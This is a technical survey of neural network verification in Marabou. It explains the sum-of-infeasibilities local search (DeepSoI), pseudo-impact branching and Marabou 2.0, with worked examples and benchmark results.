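*Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (King, Barrett and Dutertre, 2013) brought the method into an SMT solver. Most SMT solvers at the time used a version of simplex that repaired one variable at a time. Moving one variable to its bound can push others out of theirs, so these solvers had no overall measure of progress and could return to a state they had already visited. To avoid running forever, after a certain number of steps they switched to a rule that always terminates but is very slow on hard problems. If the solver minimises the total violation instead, the total never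 rises, and each time it falls, the solver can no longer return to any earlier state.

The paper's example has the equation x1 = 2·x2 − x3, with x1 between 3 and 7 and x2 at most 3. All three variables start at 1, so x1 is 2 below its lower bound and the total violation is 2. Raising x2 by 1 brings x1 to 3 and the total violation to zero. Raising x2 by 3 would bring x1 to 7 but put x2 at 4, which is 1 above its upper bound.

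In the solver CVC4, the new method solved 636 problems and the old one 629. The gain came from 18 models of biochemical reactions. The new method solved all of them, while the old one timed out on eight, each time during a single simplex call that had run for thousands of steps. On the standard benchmarks, the new method was slightly slower and solved one problem fewer. It did more work at each step, which saved time only in long searches.

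### The error of a ReLU

DeepSoI measures violations of the ReLUs instead of violations of bounds. For a ReLU with input z and output v, the error is

E = min(v − z, v)

The first term is the distance from the active phase, and the second is the distance from the inactive phase. A ReLU has to match only one of its phases, so its error is the smaller of the two distances. The SoI is the sum of these errors over all ReLUs.

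At the root of the shared example, the relaxation allowed the false solution x1 = x2 = 0, a = 1, b = 0. The error of a is min(1 − 0, 1) = 1 and the error of b is min(0 − 0, 0) = 0, so the SoI is 1.

The SoI is zero exactly at real counterexamples. The triangular relaxation ensures that v ≥ z and v ≥ 0, so neither term of the error can be negative. A ReLU's error is zero only if v = z, in which case z is at least 0 and the ReLU is correctly active, or v = 0, in which case z is at most 0 and the ReLU is correctly inactive. Errors cannot be negative, so they cannot cancel out, and an SoI of zero means that every ReLU is correct. The relaxation loosens only the ReLUs, so the assignment also satisfies the weighted sums and the input and output conditions, which makes it a real counterexample. Conversely, every real counterexample satisfies the relaxation and has an SoI of zero.

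The triangle also limits the error to −u·l/(u − l), reached at z = 0. This limit is 1 for a and 2/3 for b, and tighter bounds lower it.

### Phase patterns

A linear solver cannot minimise the SoI directly because the SoI is concave. Each of its terms is the smaller of two linear functions, which is concave, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. Moving downhill on a concave function can end in a local minimum, where every small step raises the function's value although a lower value exists elsewhere. King and colleagues' setting avoids this problem because the distance of a variable from its bounds is convex, so a solver that keeps moving downhill ends at the lowest point.

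Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing one of the two terms for each ReLU in advance, either the active term v − z or the inactive term v. The sum is then a linear function, which they call a phase pattern, and one linear program computes its minimum over the relaxation. The smallest of these minima across all phase patterns equals the minimum of the SoI, because minimizing over terms and over points gives the same result in either order.

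The table gives the cost of all four phase patterns in the shared example, for the SAT query y ≤ −0.5 and the UNSAT query y ≥ 0.25. The bounds are those at the root.

| Term for a | Term for b | Function to minimise | Cost for y ≤ −0.5 | Cost for y ≥ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | a + b | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| inactive | active | a + b − x1 + x2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| active | inactive | a + b − 2·x1 | 0 | 0.25 |
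| active | active | a + b − 3·x1 + x2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first cost can be checked by hand. The query y ≤ −0.5 requires a ≥ b + 0.5, and b ≥ 0, so a + b ≥ 0.5. In the third row, the function is zero at x1 = x2 = 0.25, a = 0.5 and b = 0, so (0.25, 0.25) is a real counterexample.

There are as many phase patterns as activation patterns, 2^n for n unfixed ReLUs, so this step alone does not reduce the work, but it lets the verifier compare patterns. If all the phases of an activation pattern were imposed as constraints, solving the linear program would show only whether a counterexample with those phases exists. A phase pattern treats the phases as soft constraints, and its cost measures how far the relaxation is from satisfying them. Each pattern has n neighbours that differ from it in a single term, so a search can move from neighbour to neighbour towards lower cost.

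### The algorithm

DeepSoI is a local search of this kind. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method that moves randomly among candidates but visits better ones more often. DeepSoI runs the following procedure at each node of the search tree.

1. Solve the relaxation. If it has no solution, return UNSAT. If its solution satisfies every ReLU, return SAT.
2. Build the first phase pattern from that solution, with the active term for each ReLU whose input is zero or more and the inactive term for the others. Minimise the pattern and call the result c.
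3. If c = 0, return SAT.
4. Pick a ReLU at random and swap its term for the other one. Minimise the new pattern and call the result c′.
5. If c′ is no larger than c, accept the new pattern. Otherwise, accept it with probability exp(−β × (c′ − c)).
6. After a rejection, keep the old pattern and add one to the count of rejections.
7. Go back to step 3, unless the count has reached the threshold T. In that case, report that the result is inconclusive.

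If DeepSoI's result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the query and runs DeepSoI again on each subquery. DeepSoI returns UNSAT in the rare case that it has tried every phase pattern and none has zero cost.

The first pattern contains the smaller term for each ReLU at the starting solution, so its value there equals the SoI. Minimising the pattern's value from there cannot increase it. Every later linear program has the same constraints and differs only in the function to minimise, so the previous solution is still feasible and the solver can continue from it.

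The parameter β controls how readily the search accepts a worse pattern. Accepting one occasionally lets the search leave a local minimum. Wu and colleagues set β to 10, so the search accepts an increase of 0.1 in the sum of infeasibilities with probability exp(−1), or about 0.37, and an increase of 0.5 with probability about 0.007. They set T to 2, so the local search at a node ends at its second rejection. If every neighbour of a pattern is worse by 0.1, the search ends there with probability 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.4. If every neighbour is worse by 0.5, it almost always ends there.

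Whether 10 is a sensible value depends on the scale of the network's weights. Multiplying a hidden ReLU's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what the network computes. But it makes the ReLU's error ten times as large, and a move's probability may fall from 0.37 to 0.00005. Wu and colleagues tuned β and T on some of their MNIST queries and used the same values for every network.

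### Two runs on the shared example

Suppose the relaxation returns x1 = −0.2, x2 = 0.3, a = 0.6 and b = 0 for the query y ≤ −0.5. The inputs to a and b are −0.4 and −0.5, so the first phase pattern uses the inactive term for both. The SoI at this point is 0.6, and minimising a + b lowers it to 0.5.

DeepSoI picks one of the two ReLUs at random. If it picks b, the cost stays at 0.5. DeepSoI always accepts a move that does not raise the cost, so b now has its active term and the search continues. If it picks a, the cost falls to 0 and the solver has a counterexample. Picking a does this from either pattern, so each attempt succeeds with probability one half, and the search needs two attempts on average. It finds the counterexample without splitting, whereas the earlier tree search needed at least one split.

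For the UNSAT query y ≥ 0.25, all four patterns have a cost of 0.25. Since no swap changes the cost, DeepSoI accepts every swap and moves among the patterns until it has tried all four, which proves the query UNSAT. This is quick with two ReLUs, but with hundreds the search could never try every pattern. The algorithm as printed also counts only rejections towards T, so it would need some other limit on a large network where swaps similarly leave the cost unchanged.

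### Convergence and completeness

Wu and colleagues prove that if the local search ran forever, it would visit every phase pattern with probability 1, and would therefore find a counterexample if one exists. This holds because the number of patterns is finite, swapping one term at a time can turn any pattern into any other, and each swap has a nonzero chance of acceptance.

This guarantee is weak, because blind random sampling of patterns would have it too. Wu and colleagues say they have no bound on how fast the search converges, and with T = 2, the search at each node stops long before the limit becomes relevant. Evidence that DeepSoI is better than blind sampling therefore has to come from experiments.

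A verifier that uses DeepSoI eventually settles every query because the surrounding tree search is complete. If the local search fails at a node, the verifier takes longer but cannot return a wrong answer as a result.

### Reluplex and PeregriNN

Reluplex repaired one ReLU at a time, which could break the linear constraints and lead to the cycling described earlier. DeepSoI considers all the ReLUs at once, and every point it visits satisfies the relaxation.

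Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRiNN*, had already given the linear solver an objective. Their verifier minimises the sum of v − z over all neurons, weighting the layers differently so that the largest discrepancies end up in the earliest layer, where it splits next. On MNIST networks, minimising the unweighted sum proved considerably more properties than solving the relaxation with no objective, except under time limits of about a second or less, and adding the weights improved the results further.

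This objective treats every ReLU as if it should be active. A ReLU with input −3 and output 0 is correct, but v − z is 3. A real counterexample with many inactive ReLUs can therefore have a higher penalty than a false solution, so the minimum may be at the false one. Without the weights, PeregriNN's objective corresponds to the phase pattern in which every ReLU has its active term. In the shared example, that pattern is the last row of the table, which happens to lead directly to a counterexample for y ≤ −0.5. DeepSoI can move to other patterns when this one fails.

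Wu and colleagues compared Marabou with DeepSoI to PeregriNN on the three MNIST networks from PeregriNN's evaluation, with 90 queries per network. Marabou with DeepSoI solved 70, 31 and 35 queries, and PeregriNN solved 64, 31 and 26. They switched off PeregriNN's initial random sampling of inputs to compare only the search procedures. They also suggest combining the two methods by using PeregriNN's objective to guide step 1 of DeepSoI, which could help because that step has no objective.

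### The ablation on 990 queries

The main experiment used 11 networks with 90 queries each:

- **MNIST:** three fully connected networks with 512 to 1,536 ReLUs.
- **TaxiNet:** three convolutional networks with 688 to 2,752 ReLUs.
- **CIFAR10:** three convolutional networks with 1,226 to 5,196 ReLUs, which classify small colour photographs.
- **Traffic signs:** two networks with 600 and 2,784 ReLUs, which classify German road signs. The queries ask whether a certain amount of haze over the image can change the answer.

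These networks are much larger than those in the 2020 experiment. Each run had one thread, 8 GB of memory and one hour. All Marabou configurations started from the same bounds and used Gurobi to solve the linear programs.

The table's first two result columns isolate the effect of the SoI. Both configurations use the branching rule from the 2020 Split-and-Conquer work, but the first only solves the relaxation at each node, while the second runs DeepSoI. The next two use pseudo-impact branching, which chooses splits based on the cost changes that the local search records. "Walksat" is a different local search, "MILP" sends the whole query to Gurobi, and ERAN is a separate verifier.

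| Networks (queries) | Relaxation only | DeepSoI | DeepSoI, pseudo-impact | Walksat, pseudo-impact | MILP | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (270) | 92 | 136 | 136 | 132 | 129 | 128 |
| TaxiNet (270) | 127 | 237 | 248 | 248 | 219 | 218 |
| CIFAR10 (270) | 65 | 161 | 166 | 162 | 144 | 149 |
| Traffic signs (180) | 180 | 179 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 168 |
| All (990) | 463 | 711 | 730 | 721 | 673 | 663 |

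(The last row gives the totals that Wu and colleagues report. In four of the columns, the results for the individual networks add up to one or two more or fewer.)

DeepSoI raised the number of solved queries from 463 to 711. The bounds, branching rule, linear solver and hardware were the same, so this is much better evidence of the method's effect than the 2020 comparison between one core and eight. On the TaxiNet network with 2,048 ReLUs, the number of solved queries rose from 2 to 70. On the network with 2,752 ReLUs, DeepSoI solved 87 queries in a total of 1,034 seconds, while the relaxation alone solved 64 in 69,715 seconds.

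The exception is the traffic sign networks, where the relaxation alone solved all 180 queries and DeepSoI solved 179 in nearly twice the time. A single number, the amount of haze, describes the whole input region in these queries, so plain splitting already works well and the local search is mostly overhead.

The result also holds for a different choice of wrong class. In the main experiment, each MNIST and CIFAR10 query tests whether the network can misclassify an image as a randomly chosen wrong class. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the class the network ranks second most likely, which should be the easiest mistake to provoke. The relaxation alone solved 153 of these 540 queries, and DeepSoI solved 294.

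The older Reluplex procedure in Marabou solved 263 of the original 990 queries. So solving the plain relaxation and splitting did far better than Reluplex's repairs, even without the SoI. Some of that improvement may come from Gurobi, which can be faster than Marabou's own simplex code.

### MCMC against a greedier search

The Walksat configuration tests whether the MCMC acceptance rule matters. It is based on Walksat, a well-known local search for Boolean satisfiability, and moves to a neighbouring phase pattern with a lower cost if one exists, or to a random neighbour otherwise. It solved 721 queries, compared with 730 for MCMC.

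The difference is small but probably more than chance. Wu and colleagues list results for the MCMC configuration again in their appendix, with slightly different running times, which suggests a separate run. MCMC again solved 730 queries in total, and no network's count changed by more than one. On the 540 queries about the second most likely class, MCMC solved 307 and Walksat 293, and MCMC was ahead on all six networks. Still, most of the benefit comes from minimising the SoI, since either search solves over 250 more queries than the relaxation alone.

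### MILP and ERAN

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gives each unfixed ReLU a binary variable that selects its phase, and a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi then does its own splitting. MILP solved 673 queries, 57 fewer than DeepSoI with pseudo-impact branching. It solved more than DeepSoI on the smallest MNIST network (77 against 70) and the smallest CIFAR10 network (76 against 73). DeepSoI solved many more on the deepest CIFAR10 network (51 against 30) and on the TaxiNet network with 2,048 ReLUs (71 against 40).

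ERAN computes bounds by passing sets of possible values through the network layer by layer, and calls Gurobi for queries that the bounds do not resolve. It was among the best tools in the 2021 verification competition, and Wu and colleagues chose it because it runs on CPUs, as Marabou does. It solved 663 queries, or 645 with tighter but slower bounds. They left out the leading GPU-based verifiers and say they do not claim to outperform all other tools. The ablation is also more informative about the SoI than these comparisons are, because the tools differ in many other ways.

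With a time limit below 30 seconds, ERAN solved more queries than any other configuration, but the three versions that minimise the SoI overtook it at longer limits. Wu and colleagues suggest that their method spends more time at each node and that on easy queries it may be better to split at once. A plain tree search solves one linear program per node. With T = 2, a node where DeepSoI fails normally needs at least four: one for the relaxation, one for the first phase pattern and two for the rejected swaps. The later ones take less time because the solver continues from the previous solution, but they don't help on a query that a few quick splits would settle. King and colleagues found the same trade-off between easy and hard problems in 2013.

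### Why the gain is mostly on SAT queries

Wu and colleagues gave DeepSoI and ERAN two threads each to see which queries account for DeepSoI's advantage. DeepSoI, running its two branching rules in parallel, solved 742 queries, while ERAN solved 673. DeepSoI solved many more of the SAT queries. The tools did about equally well on UNSAT queries, where both solved most of them quickly and each solved a few that the other did not.

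If a query is SAT, at least one phase pattern has cost zero at the root and at every other node whose region still contains a counterexample. The local search may find such a pattern at any of these nodes, long before the tree search has fixed enough ReLUs to make the relaxation exact. If a query is UNSAT, no phase pattern anywhere in the tree has cost zero, so every local search must fail, except in the few regions small enough to try every pattern. The proof still depends on the relaxation having no solution in each branch.

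On UNSAT queries, the local search can therefore help only indirectly. The costs it records can improve the choice of splits, and the linear solver may find tighter bounds while it minimises one phase pattern after another.

### The rejection threshold

Wu and colleagues examined the second of these effects by varying T, the setting to which they found the method most sensitive. They replaced Gurobi with Marabou's own simplex engine, which carries the bounds it derives in one minimisation into the next. They also fixed the order of the splits so that the branching rule could not influence the result. They ran 180 queries each on the smallest MNIST and TaxiNet networks. The last two rows are averages over the UNSAT queries solved under every setting.

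| Threshold T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT queries solved | 192 | 199 | 196 | 204 | 203 | 207 |
| UNSAT queries solved | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Average time (seconds) | 98 | 129 | 84 | 108 | 137 | 188 |
| Average number of nodes | 12,948 | 12,712 | 6,122 | 5,586 | 6,404 | 8,948 |

A longer local search solved more SAT queries. The number of UNSAT queries solved barely changed, but raising T from 2 to 3 halved the size of the search tree on those queries. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the bounds that the simplex engine derives during local search. Simplex repeatedly rewrites the equations so that some variables are sums of others, and each new form can yield a tighter bound. The smaller trees suggest that these bounds add information beyond the bounds Marabou computes in advance by passing intervals through the layers.

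Above T = 4, the trees grew again and the average time rose to 188 seconds. Wu and colleagues do not explain why. The best threshold for UNSAT queries here was 3 or 4, while the main experiment used 2. However, that experiment used Gurobi, which did not return such bounds to Marabou, so a longer local search was less useful.

### Smaller perturbations than AutoAttack found

If the main benefit is finding counterexamples, an adversarial attack might find them with less computation, since it searches for inputs that fool a network without trying to prove that none exist. Wu and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack, a strong combination of four attack algorithms, on 40 images for each of the three MNIST networks, or 120 cases.

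For each case, they first used AutoAttack to find the smallest change to the pixels that makes the network misclassify the image. AutoAttack takes the size of the allowed change as an input, so they ran it repeatedly in a binary search until they narrowed the size to within 0.001. They then used Marabou to search for a counterexample with a change 2% smaller, and kept reducing the size until Marabou proved that none existed or 30 minutes ran out.

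Marabou found a smaller change in 64 of the 120 cases (53.3%). The median reduction was 22% and the largest was 58%. A 22% reduction takes about a dozen successful steps of 2%, so AutoAttack often missed the true minimum by a wide margin. Where the process ended with an UNSAT proof, the result is also known to be close to the exact minimum for the wrong class being tested, which no attack can establish.

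Part of this margin arises because AutoAttack was not designed for this use. If it fails once at a size where a counterexample exists, the binary search skips all smaller sizes. Marabou had less room to improve on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches directly for the smallest change. It found a smaller change in 85.2% of cases, but the median reduction was only 6% and the largest 14%.

The experiment shows that Marabou with DeepSoI can solve some SAT queries that a strong attack misses, but not how many of the SAT queries in the main experiment were of this kind. If a verifier ran an attack first and started DeepSoI only when the attack failed, DeepSoI's advantage on SAT queries would probably be smaller than the 2022 figures suggest.

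### Soy and later versions of Marabou

*Soy* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same search to a robotics problem. The systems follow different linear rules in different modes, and exactly one mode applies at each moment. A walking robot, for example, must place each foot on exactly one of several stepping stones. The solver must find a sequence of modes that takes the system to its goal. Each mode has a variable that should be 0 or 1, and the relaxation allows values in between. The error at a given step is 1 minus the largest of these variables, so it is zero only when the system is fully in one mode. A sequence of modes replaces the phase pattern, and the acceptance rule is the same.

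Soy improves on how DeepSoI proposes the next candidate. DeepSoI picks any ReLU at random and uses its record of past candidates only to check whether it has tried them all. When a candidate has a positive cost, no solution with those phases exists. Soy stores this as a clause, along with shorter clauses that it derives when the relaxation has no solution. It starts each proposal from a constraint that the current solution violates, then uses a Boolean satisfiability solver to find a complete sequence that satisfies all the clauses so far, so it never proposes the same failed sequence twice.

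With all its techniques, Soy solved all 400 problems. Without the SoI search it solved 203, including only 14 of the 200 problems in which a paddle has to turn a ball. Without clauses and logical reasoning it solved 329. When it picked a new mode at random, as Walksat would, without using the clauses, it still solved all 400 but took 44% longer. Gurobi solved 399 in about twice the total time, although it was faster on the stepping-stone problems.

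These problems require finding a solution, not proving that none exists, so they resemble SAT queries, where DeepSoI also performs best. The results show that the search works beyond ReLU networks and can use learned clauses, but not whether Soy's proposals would help as much in Marabou, where the search chooses among thousands of ReLUs.

DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as Marabou's default procedure (Wu and colleagues, 2024) and now covers the other piecewise-linear functions that the tool supports. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists a "specialized convex optimization procedure" as part of that year's Marabou entry, alongside bound computation and Split-and-Conquer. Davis and colleagues tested Marabou again in 2026 but varied the branching rule and not the local search, so the 2022 ablation remains the most direct measurement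 of the SoI's contribution to neural network verification.

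## Pseudo-impact branching and the defaults of Marabou 2.0, 2022–2024

When DeepSoI searches for a counterexample at a node, each attempt swaps the term of one ReLU and solves a linear program to measure how far the minimised cost moves. The change gives some indication of how much that ReLU matters to the query. Wu and colleagues (2022) turned these measurements into a branching heuristic called pseudo-impact, for use when the search fails. It needs no extra linear programs and later became Marabou's default.

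### How the local search scores ReLUs

Ideally, the verifier would split on the ReLU with the largest effect on the sum of infeasibilities. Fixing a phase brings the subquery closer to a counterexample if it lowers the sum, or closer to having no solution if it raises the sum, in which case the branch may soon close. Measuring this effect for every unfixed ReLU at every node would take too long, so pseudo-impact estimates it from the swaps that DeepSoI already makes.

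1. Give every ReLU a score PI of 0.
2. Whenever DeepSoI proposes to swap a ReLU's term, compare the old minimised cost c with the new one c′ and compute Δ = |c − c′|.
3. Update that ReLU's score to γ × PI + (1 − γ) × Δ, with γ = 0.5.
4. When DeepSoI gives up and the verifier has to split, choose the unfixed ReLU with the highest score.

Because Δ is an absolute value, a rise in cost counts as much as a fall. The update happens whether or not DeepSoI accepts the swap, so even a failed local search improves the scores.

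Step 3 is an exponential moving average. With γ = 0.5, the latest swap of a ReLU has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Wu and colleagues prefer recent measurements because they are more likely to apply to the current phase pattern. A swap's effect on the cost depends on the terms of all the other ReLUs, which change as the search proceeds.

VSIDS, the rule used in satisfiability solvers, also favours recent events, but it lowers the scores of all variables over time. Pseudo-impact changes a ReLU's score only when DeepSoI tries that ReLU again. A ReLU that had a large effect in one part of the search tree can therefore keep its high score in another part, where it may no longer matter.

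Starting scores at zero also favours ReLUs that DeepSoI has tried often. A single swap that changes the cost by 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, while three swaps that each change it by 0.3 give 0.15, then 0.225, then about 0.26. A ReLU that DeepSoI has never tried has a score of 0 and ranks below any ReLU with a positive score, however important it is. Since DeepSoI stops at its second rejection, it may test only one or two ReLUs at a node, so in a network with thousands of ReLUs almost all scores are zero at first.

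Wu and colleagues therefore use a static order, such as the one given by polarity or BaBSR, instead of pseudo-impact scores while the depth of the tree is below about three. This is sensible, but it means that pseudo-impact does not guide the splits that affect the size of the tree most.

### Scores on the shared example

Suppose DeepSoI starts on the query y ≤ −0.5 from the phase pattern with the inactive term for both ReLUs. This pattern has a cost of 0.5.

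- Swapping the term of b leaves the cost at 0.5. So Δ = 0, and b keeps a score of 0.
- Swapping the term of a lowers the cost to 0. So Δ = 0.5, and a gets a score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Pseudo-impact would split on a, as would the polarity heuristic, and this split closes a branch immediately. But the verifier would never make the split, because a cost of 0 means that it already has a counterexample. The scores matter only at nodes where no swap has brought the cost to 0.

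For the UNSAT query y ≥ 0.25, all four phase patterns have a cost of 0.25, so every Δ is 0 and the two ReLUs tie. Splitting on b gives the smaller tree, but the scores don't reflect this, and the polarity heuristic ranks a first.

In the example, the polarities are the same for both queries, but the costs depend on the condition on y, so pseudo-impact can rank the ReLUs differently for different properties of the same network.

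Unlike polarity, pseudo-impact depends on the scale of the weights, as DeepSoI's acceptance rule does. Multiplying the weight into a by ten and dividing the weight out of it by ten would leave its polarity at 0 but raise its pseudo-impact score from 0.25 to 2.5. In a network whose layers have very different scales, the ranking may partly reflect those differences.

### The analogy with pseudo-costs

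Pseudo-impact branching takes its name from pseudo-costs, a long-established branching method in integer programming. An integer programming solver first solves a relaxed problem in which integer variables can take fractional values. If the solution has x = 2.4, the solver can branch into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3, and each branch usually has a worse optimum than the relaxed problem. The solver records how much worse, and uses the average from past branches on x to predict the effect of branching on x again. It gives priority to the variable with the largest predicted effect.

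Pseudo-impact adapts the idea behind pseudo-costs, which track how an objective changed after past splits. A pseudo-impact score instead tracks how the function being minimised changed when the solver swapped one of its terms, while both phases of the ReLU remained possible. A swap takes much less computation than a split, but it is only indirect evidence of what the split would do.

Integer programming solvers usually keep separate pseudo-costs for the two directions of a branch. Pseudo-impact keeps one number per ReLU, so it cannot show whether both phases would make progress or only one. Polarity was designed to avoid unbalanced splits, but pseudo-impact has no mechanism for this.

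### The comparison with polarity inside DeepSoI

The 2022 ablation compared the two rules. Both configurations ran DeepSoI with the same acceptance rule, bounds, linear solver and time limit, and differed only in how they chose splits. The table gives the results for each of the 11 networks, with 90 queries per network.

| Network | ReLUs | Polarity | Pseudo-impact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
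| MNIST1 | 512 | 66 | 70 | +4 |
| MNIST2 | 1,024 | 36 | 31 | −5 |
| MNIST3 | 1,536 | 34 | 35 | +1 |
| TaxiNet 1 | 688 | 80 | 89 | +9 |
| TaxiNet 2 | 2,048 | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| TaxiNet 3 | 2,752 | 87 | 88 | +1 |
| CIFAR10, base | 1,226 | 69 | 73 | +4 |
| CIFAR10, wide | 4,804 | 41 | 42 | +1 |
| CIFAR10, deep | 5,196 | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| Traffic signs 1 | 600 | 89 | 90 | +1 |
| Traffic signs 2 | 2,784 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

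Wu and colleagues report totals of 730 for pseudo-impact and 711 for polarity. The polarity column adds up to 713, so the true difference may be 17 rather than 19. They also write that polarity solved five more queries on MNIST1, but according to their figures it did so on MNIST2, and pseudo-impact solved four more on MNIST1.

Either way, the gain is small compared with the 248 queries that minimising the SoI had already added. It is also concentrated in MNIST1, TaxiNet 1 and the base CIFAR10 network, each the smallest of its group, which together account for 17 additional queries. Gains and losses cancel exactly across the other eight networks.

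The same pattern appears on the 540 queries about the second most likely class, where pseudo-impact solved 307 and polarity 294. Pseudo-impact solved nine more than polarity on MNIST1, five more on the base CIFAR10 network, one fewer on MNIST2, and the same number on the other three. One plausible reason is that DeepSoI tries a larger share of the ReLUs in a smaller network before time runs out, so more of the scores come from real measurements. Wu and colleagues also tuned γ on some of the MNIST queries, which may have helped pseudo-impact slightly on those networks.

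Running times were mixed as well. On TaxiNet 1, pseudo-impact solved 89 queries in 1,390 seconds, while polarity needed 4,257 seconds for 80. On the smaller traffic sign network, pseudo-impact solved one more query than polarity but took 15,238 seconds, compared with 4,900 for polarity.

Each rule did better on some networks, so Wu and colleagues combined them in the parallel version, which solved 742 queries. Picking the better rule for each network in advance would have solved only 735, so the two rules must also succeed on different queries within the same network. However, some of the improvement may not come from the branching rules. The parallel version ran two threads for an hour each, and two runs of a randomised search can succeed on different queries even with identical settings. Running two copies of pseudo-impact would have separated the effects.

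### Later tests on other networks

Pseudo-impact did much worse when Swisa and Katz used it as a baseline on the ACAS Xu networks. On 170 safety queries with a one-hour limit, pseudo-impact timed out on 63, polarity on 27 and BaBSR on 25. On 2,970 robustness queries, pseudo-impact timed out on 563, polarity on 144 and BaBSR on 176. Pseudo-impact also found only 88 counterexamples in these queries, while polarity found 252.

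All the configurations made their first three splits using the strategy that Marabou applies at the start of a pseudo-impact search, so the deficit arose further down the tree, where pseudo-impact relies on its own scores. Part of the cause may be that these scores don't reflect a ReLU's position in the network, which Marabou's polarity rule takes into account. A swap in the last hidden layer can change the cost just as much as one in the first, but a split in the last layer tightens far fewer bounds. ACAS Xu has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so the difference could be large.

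In 2026, Davis and colleagues still described pseudo-impact as the state-of-the-art heuristic in Marabou, but their results are less clear-cut. They gave each query four cores and 30 minutes. The last column shows results with lookahead added for the top five levels of the tree.

| Benchmark (queries) | BaBSR | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns (235) | 30 | 19 | 24 |
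| Computer systems (120) | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 (500) | 183 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 (500) | 370 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 (500) | 281 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 (500) | 248 | 240 | 240 |
| All (2,355) | 1,192 | 1,174 | 1,201 |

Pseudo-impact outperformed BaBSR on the two MNIST networks with the fewest layers but did worse on the two with the most. The gap was widest on the network with 20 narrow layers. This fits the explanation that pseudo-impact does worse on deep networks because it ignores which layer a ReLU is in, although nobody has tested that directly.

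Lookahead chooses the split at the levels where pseudo-impact has the least data. On the computer-systems networks, adding lookahead to pseudo-impact raised the number of solved queries from 82 to 94, while adding it to BaBSR left the number at 80. On the three wider MNIST networks, lookahead made almost no difference to pseudo-impact's results.

### What Marabou 2.0 adopted

*Marabou 2.0*, the system description by Wu and colleagues (2024), describes a version of Marabou that uses the 2022 methods by default. Marabou now runs DeepSoI in place of Reluplex and splits on the constraint with the highest pseudo-impact, a score the description calls "pseudocost". At each new search node, it also recomputes bounds with DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons, and passes the results to the search. Users can still choose another branching rule. Isac lists polarity,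 BaBSR and a rule based on ReLU violations.

Marabou can solve the linear programs with its own simplex engine or with Gurobi, which can be faster but requires a licence. It can also compute bounds and then send the whole query to Gurobi instead of running its own search, which is useful because the two approaches tend to succeed on different queries.

For parallel runs, Marabou offers Split-and-Conquer, which splits on inputs when there are at most ten, and a newer portfolio mode. In portfolio mode, every worker solves the whole query with a different random seed, so each local search tries different swaps.

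A portfolio suits SAT queries because only one worker has to find a counterexample. In the shared example with y ≤ −0.5, each swap finds the counterexample with probability 1/2. With four workers, the probability that at least one succeeds on its first swap is 1 − (1/2)^4, or 15/16.

On an UNSAT query, each worker must close every branch of its own tree to finish, so adding workers doesn't divide the work. The portfolio finishes when its fastest worker does. Different swaps lead to different pseudo-impact scores and therefore different splits, so the proofs can differ in size, but not necessarily by much. In the instructions that accompany the *Marabou* code, the developers nevertheless recommend the portfolio for fewer than about 30 threads and suggest Split-and-Conquer when many more are available. They give no measurements to support that threshold.

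### Case splits as changes of bounds

Marabou 2.0 also changed how the simplex engine carries out a split. For each ReLU with input z and output v, it adds a variable s = v − z before the search starts. For ReLU a in the shared example, this is s = a − 2·x1. The variable can never be negative, and the two phases become simple upper bounds:

- active: s ≤ 0, which forces a = 2·x1
- inactive: a ≤ 0, which forces a = 0

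This variable lets the simplex engine handle a split by just changing a bound, when it might otherwise have to add a new equation and rebuild its entire table of equations. Wu and colleagues found that this reduced the engine's running time by more than 50%. The search also uses much less memory, because it no longer saves a copy of the table at every split.

The same variable is convenient for DeepSoI because s is the ReLU's active error term and v is its inactive one. A phase pattern is then a sum of variables the solver already has, one for each ReLU.

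### The test on 745 queries

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 benchmark instances from four applications:

- **Robot navigation:** whether a network that steers a robot can send it into an endless loop.
- **Traffic signs:** whether haze can change how a network classifies a sign.
- **Activation patterns:** whether certain patterns of active neurons in the ACAS Xu networks always lead to the same decision.
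- **Explanations:** a procedure that calls Marabou repeatedly to find which pixels determine how a network classifies a digit.

Each version ran on one core with 8 GB of memory and a one-hour limit, without an external solver. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 instances (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%). Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

Results for single queries varied widely. On one SAT query from the robot-navigation set, the time fell from 2,438 seconds to 0.6, while on another it rose from 0.2 seconds to 43. Such differences are to be expected, because either version can find a counterexample early or late by chance. The UNSAT queries are a better measure of the whole system's speed. For one of the robot's networks, the early version timed out on all five queries, while Marabou 2.0 proved all five UNSAT in 365 to 816 seconds.

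This gain cannot be credited to DeepSoI and pseudo-impact alone, because almost everything else changed too. Marabou 2.0 computes bounds with DeepPoly, while the early version used an older analysis called symbolic bound propagation. Tighter bounds fix more ReLUs and shrink the search tree whatever the branching rule. A better data structure also made one preprocessing step, which had sometimes been a bottleneck, about 60 times as fast. If simplex takes up most of the running time, halving its time alone makes a query nearly twice as fast.

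The tenfold gains could come from the bounds, the preprocessing, the search or a combination of these, but faster simplex cannot explain them. The comparison never changes just one component at a time, so the 2022 ablation is much better evidence for the search methods, although it used Gurobi to solve its linear programs and tested mostly different networks.

Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition, with 594 solved instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 721 and ran on GPUs, which Marabou does not use.

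### Context-dependent data structures

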